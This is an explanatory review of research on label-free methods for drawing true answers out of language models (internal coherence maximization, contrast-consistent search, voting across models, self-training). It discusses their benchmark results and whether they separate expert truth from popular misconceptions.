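Wen and colleagues used internal coherence maximization to label 2,560 TruthfulQA statements with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained the model on those labels and tested it on 1,000 other statements. They also ran the method on school maths, on choosing the better of two replies to a user, and on guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

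| Source of the labels | Misconceptions | School maths | Better reply | Blog author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, model asked directly | 60 | 48 | 50 | about 65 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Internal coherence maximization | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Golden labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – | 80.5 |

On the misconceptions, internal coherence maximization closed about 97 percent of the gap between asking the model directly and using golden labels. Contrast-consistent search closed 9 percent, even though the researchers used the answer key to pick its best layer and the better of its two readings. GPT-4o, a chat model trained heavily on human feedback, produced labels nine points less useful than the base model's own.

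Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out that some of that success came from the consistency rule, which leaked part of the answer key. But when Wen's team removed the rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, so the leak can't explain most of the 31-point improvement.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows what a method that copied the public would score on these statements. One of them is that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rain than Boston, which is true and which most people would probably accept. If many of the statements are like this, a method that copied the public might score 70 percent, and if few are, it might score 30. Surveying people on the 1,000 test statements would measure this score. It would also show whether the remaining 90 or so errors were popular myths, since a method that gets 91 percent right overall could still fail on most of the strongest misconceptions.

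Another of Wen's experiments gives some reason to worry about this. It compared labels from internal coherence maximization with golden labels, some of which had been flipped at random to make the two sets equally accurate. The model did better with the labels from internal coherence maximization, presumably because the method's mistakes fit the model's concept of truth. Labeling a myth as true because the model learned it from its training text would be that kind of mistake.

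The 92 percent that the model reached with golden labels is the only check on its knowledge, and an imperfect one. Thousands of labelled examples from one benchmark may teach a model the benchmark's patterns, for instance that the less exciting answer is usually right. The benchmark has been public since 2021, so it may also have been in Llama's training text. Wen and colleagues couldn't search that text, but argue that memorisation is unlikely because the model did so badly when asked directly. That is weak evidence, because the model's 92 percent with labels shows that asking directly doesn't bring out all its knowledge.

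On TruthfulQA, the method fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama but nearly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why such methods work. It treats internal coherence maximization, bootstrapping and debate between models as ways of finding the set of answers that is jointly most likely according to the pretrained model. This should improve accuracy because the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generated its data. However, that process includes people writing down myths, so the most coherent answers may be the popular ones. The TruthfulQA result suggests that the true answers usually formed the more coherent pattern under the heading "I think this claim is True/False".

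### Blog authors, where people are only weak

The blog task comes closer to superhuman ability, but it doesn't test resistance to popular error. The five annotators, native speakers hired online for their reading and writing experience, scored only 53.8 percent on 48 pairs of posts intended as training examples. They scored 60 percent on the test pairs, which means, after correcting for guessing, that they could tell the author's gender for about a fifth of them. The gap therefore comes from their ignorance.

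The model's score with golden labels shows that it held the relevant knowledge, and internal coherence maximization brought out nearly all of it. This is good evidence that a label-free method can outperform the people who would otherwise supply the labels. It doesn't show that the method would still outperform them if they and the training text agreed on a wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and coding. But the scores came from a different reward model rather than an expert answer key, so a popular error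 that this model also made would not have lowered them.

### Truth against political leaning

The experiments by Canavan and colleagues are less like real use than Wen's, but they are more like a divergent item because each contains something other than the truth that a method could pick up instead. The clearest case is the PolitiFact statements, which nearly every method sorted by political leaning instead of accuracy. One of the failing probes had been trained on labelled examples about which of two numbers is larger, with no political content, yet it still tracked political stance better than accuracy.

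The pooled probes that avoided this problem summed scores from 128 or 256 directions in the model's activations. In a similar experiment on online comments, the model was prompted to identify the sexually explicit ones, but most methods labelled comments at least as much by toxicity as by sexual explicitness. The pooled probes failed there too. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided the problem, and it had failed on the political statements. Without an answer key, no one could have told which method to trust on which set.

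These results concern Democrats and Republicans, not experts and lay people, but politically charged survey questions carry the same risk. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, may also not have known the facts, since fact-checkers often examine details such as a spending figure or a voting record. In that case, the methods could only have found political stance. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the methods with probes and prompts that used golden labels, but sorting the statements by what the model knew would have been a stricter check.

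In another experiment, the team added a sentence to school maths problems. It read "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is X", where X was the result of one of two proposed solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The model got many of these problems right without the added sentence, so it could evidently do them. The lost points are therefore elicitation failures, and in that respect this is the cleanest of the three experiments.

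It's less clear what the professor result implies for questions on which experts and the public disagree. A myth about blood normally reaches the model through its training text, not through a sentence in the prompt. A method that picks out whatever a professor would say might score very well on these questions without tracking truth, because the professor is right about them.

Canavan's team used a 70-billion-parameter model on the mixture of maths solutions and political value statements, and measured what share of the total spread in scores came from variation among the maths solutions. That share is 50 percent if both kinds of statement get the same distribution of scores, and close to 100 percent if the value statements all score near the middle. No label-free method reached 60 percent, although some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 percent of the time.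 A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), also reports that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct.

The same team varied the balance between true and false statements. Contrast-consistent search did much worse when the maths set contained only correct solutions than when it was balanced, but about as well or better when the set contained only incorrect ones. Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the second result. On a more realistic task, distinguishing malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, no label-free method did well once 99 percent or more of the training examples were safe. A list of popular myths would also be unbalanced, since every statement on it is false. Writing each question as a pair of opposite statements avoids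 the problem.

Some evidence suggests that models at least represent truth and popular belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe that separated falsehoods people believed in a past era from falsehoods they didn't believe. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to that of a truth probe. If this holds for present-day myths, Burns was right to hope that the two features are distinguishable. But the researchers trained both probes with labels, and they caution that truth probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. A label-free method would still have to find the truth direction rather than the popular-belief direction.

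### Asking several models and counting votes

Perhaps the simplest label-free method is to ask one model many times, or several models, and take a vote. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification*, drawing 25 answers from each of five chat models of 4 to 235 billion parameters, for 125 votes per question. They compared a plain majority vote with four other rules, including votes weighted by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule. They used 100 yes-or-no questions each on general facts, common sense and future events, along with 35 from Humanity's Last Exam.

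No rule consistently beat a single answer from a single model. On the forecasts, whose outcomes were unknown when the models were trained, every rule was about as accurate as a coin toss. This would be expected if the models lacked the knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about elicitation.

On the 35 exam questions, the models answered between 10 and 28 percent correctly on a single attempt, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and majority voting changed this very little. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule, so that it picked the answer that was less popular than predicted, gave the right answer on 28 of the 35 questions (80 percent). The paper takes the low scores as a sign that the models are systematically attracted to the wrong answer.

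The exam's filter, which kept short-answer questions only if leading models failed them, probably accounts for much of this. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of the right one, so later models that share the earlier ones' mistakes will score below chance, and any rule that reverses their answers will appear to work. On the other question sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance. Some of the exam's answer keys are probably wrong as well. With 35 questions and no check on whether the models held the correct answers, it's hard to separate these explanations.

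The public gets these questions wrong out of ignorance, but the models behave as if they had a misconception, because their wrong answers agree. Denisov-Blanch et al. found the same pattern in mathematics. On one set of competition problems, when a model's most frequent answer was wrong, a single answer made up 65 to 87 percent of its wrong responses. On a harder set, the range was 20 to 63 percent. When several models got a problem in the easier set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time.

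Models agree with one another partly for reasons other than shared knowledge. In one experiment, models had to choose A, B, C or D in response to strings of 32 random characters. The questions had no correct answers, yet some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Votes from different models are therefore less independent than they look, and adding more votes can't cancel out a myth that appears in all the models' training data.

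The experiment leaves open whether a model's predictions about *people* would help, because the prompt for the surprisingly popular rule asked what percentage of language models would answer yes. On the question about veins, a model might correctly expect most models to reject the blue-blood myth and most people to accept it. Only the prediction about people would then show that the popular answer is suspect.

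In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested a related family of rules, which also ask each voter to predict the other votes. Four language models judged 871 code reviews, and every variant was about one point, or nine items, less accurate than a plain majority vote. The reported significance levels, 0.031 to 0.0039, are what an exact test gives if a rule overturns the majority on six to nine items and is wrong every time. So the rules hardly ever changed the majority's answer, which is a sign that the four voters were much alike.

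A smaller trial on 150 questions, some from TruthfulQA, showed the same pattern. The rules did improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, with calibration errors 21 to 32 percent smaller than under majority voting. That could help decide which divergent items to send to a human expert, but it doesn't get the expert answer out of the models. Liu's code reviews also have no lay answer, so they can't show how the rules handle a popular error.

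### Training a model on its own answers

Researchers can also use voting to train a model. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the responses that agree with its most common answer. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, compared TTRL with their variant, EVOL-RL, which also gives extra credit to unusual lines of reasoning. They trained base models on maths problems without giving them the answers, then tested them on other exams, including the graduate-level questions of GPQA.

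Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, also removed the human-written problems. Their chat models receive only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and write their own training questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of GPQA questions that each model answered correctly, with a range where there were three different training sets.

| Model | Training | Before | After |
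|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | TTRL | 34.4 | 35.1–36.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | EVOL-RL | 34.4 | 37.2–38.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | TTRL | 34.9 | 38.1–43.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | EVOL-RL | 34.9 | 43.5–45.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, with reasoning | Its own questions | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, with reasoning | Its own questions | 43.9 | 48.0 |

The gains are real but modest. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. After correcting for guessing, the best Qwen result corresponds to an increase from 13 to 27 percent in the share of questions answered correctly without guessing. Sick's percentages are consistent with the commonly used subset of 198 questions. If that subset was used, the smaller Gemma model got 13 more questions right and the larger one eight more. Chance alone could move a single score by three or four percentage points.

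Zhou's experiment trained the models on maths problems without answers, which can't have taught them any chemistry or biology. They already had whatever facts they used on GPQA, so the training must have improved how they reason with those facts. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on SuperGPQA also rose, from 26.5 to 30.2 percent with EVOL-RL and to 29.7 percent with TTRL. GPQA and SuperGPQA contain almost only ignorance gaps, so these results are about bringing out specialised knowledge.

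Zhou and colleagues also examined a case closer to popular error, in which the majority answer is wrong. They took maths problems on which the 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer was incorrect and measured the share on which at least one of its other answers was right. Between two points in training, this share fell from 45.1 to 38.3 percent under TTRL, as the model's answers converged on its mistakes and it lost correct alternatives. Under EVOL-RL, the share rose from 45.3 to 55.5 percent.

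EVOL-RL doesn't correct a wrong majority answer, though. Its rewards range from 0.5 to 1 for agreeing with the majority and from −1 to −0.5 for disagreeing, so the most original minority answer still gets a lower reward than the least original majority answer. If a model gives the blue-blood explanation in most of its attempts, both methods will train it towards that explanation, but EVOL-RL will eliminate the physiologists' answer more slowly.

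Sick's method has two filters that might seem able to catch a myth, such as when a model writes a question about why veins look blue and supplies the popular answer. The first requires the model to give the same answer when it sees its question afresh and when the question is reworded. The second removes questions that the model already answers the same way every time.

1. It answers the question again, in the original wording and in a paraphrase, and gives the popular answer both times. The question passes.
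2. If it gives the popular answer in every further attempt, the program discards the question as too easy, and the myth survives untouched.
3. If it gives the physiologists' answer in one attempt out of eight, the program keeps the question. A copy of the model that can see the popular answer then guides the training, which probably makes the physiologists' answer rarer.

Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the filters measure self-consistency, not correctness, and say that their method can only amplify knowledge the model already has. They also tested the method with the filters off and 75 percent of the supplied answers replaced by wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.9 points, to 40.8 percent, which was still above the model's initial 37.5 percent. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, it fell by 5.7 points. But the researchers inserted these errors, so the test does not show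 that the method is robust to errors the model itself would rate as plausible.

### What chat models say by default

The last piece of evidence comes from chat models already trained on human feedback, not from a label-free method, and bears on whether there is anything left to elicit. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether they would support various policies. Five of the topics had a firm expert consensus: limits on carbon emissions, GM food, free trade, fluoride in drinking water, and vaccination as a condition of attending public school. Each of these topics came as two opposite proposals, so the four models cast 40 votes on them.

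The models took the experts' side in 39. The exception was Claude Sonnet, which voted against banning GM food but also against allowing it "because they are safe to consume". Copying the public would have produced much of this agreement, since most Americans in Pew's 2014 survey favoured compulsory childhood vaccines and half attributed climate change to human activity. GM food, the topic of the exception, is the only one of the five topics known to have divided experts and the public in the surveys described above.

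Political leaning could also explain some of the agreement. The models' default votes leaned liberal on topics without an expert consensus, such as immigration and universal healthcare. Support for limits on carbon emissions fits the same pattern, so a model could reach the experts' position on emissions without weighing any evidence. Support for low tariffs fits it less clearly. Gürdal and Torul's economics statements are a harder test than these five topics, and even the best model often missed the panel's most common answer on them.

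Fulay's team also had the models predict how 100 invented American voters would vote, using biographies that GPT-4o had written. GPT-4o predicted that 96 percent would vote to allow GM food because it is safe. GPT-4o mini predicted 53 percent and Claude Haiku 77 percent. In Pew's 2019–20 survey, more Americans called GM food unsafe than safe. The wording differs, and voters might allow a food they have doubts about, but GPT-4o still seems to be wrong about which answer is more popular. Any method that relies on a model's own estimate of lay opinion would go wrong on this question, and detecting the error would require a survey of real people.
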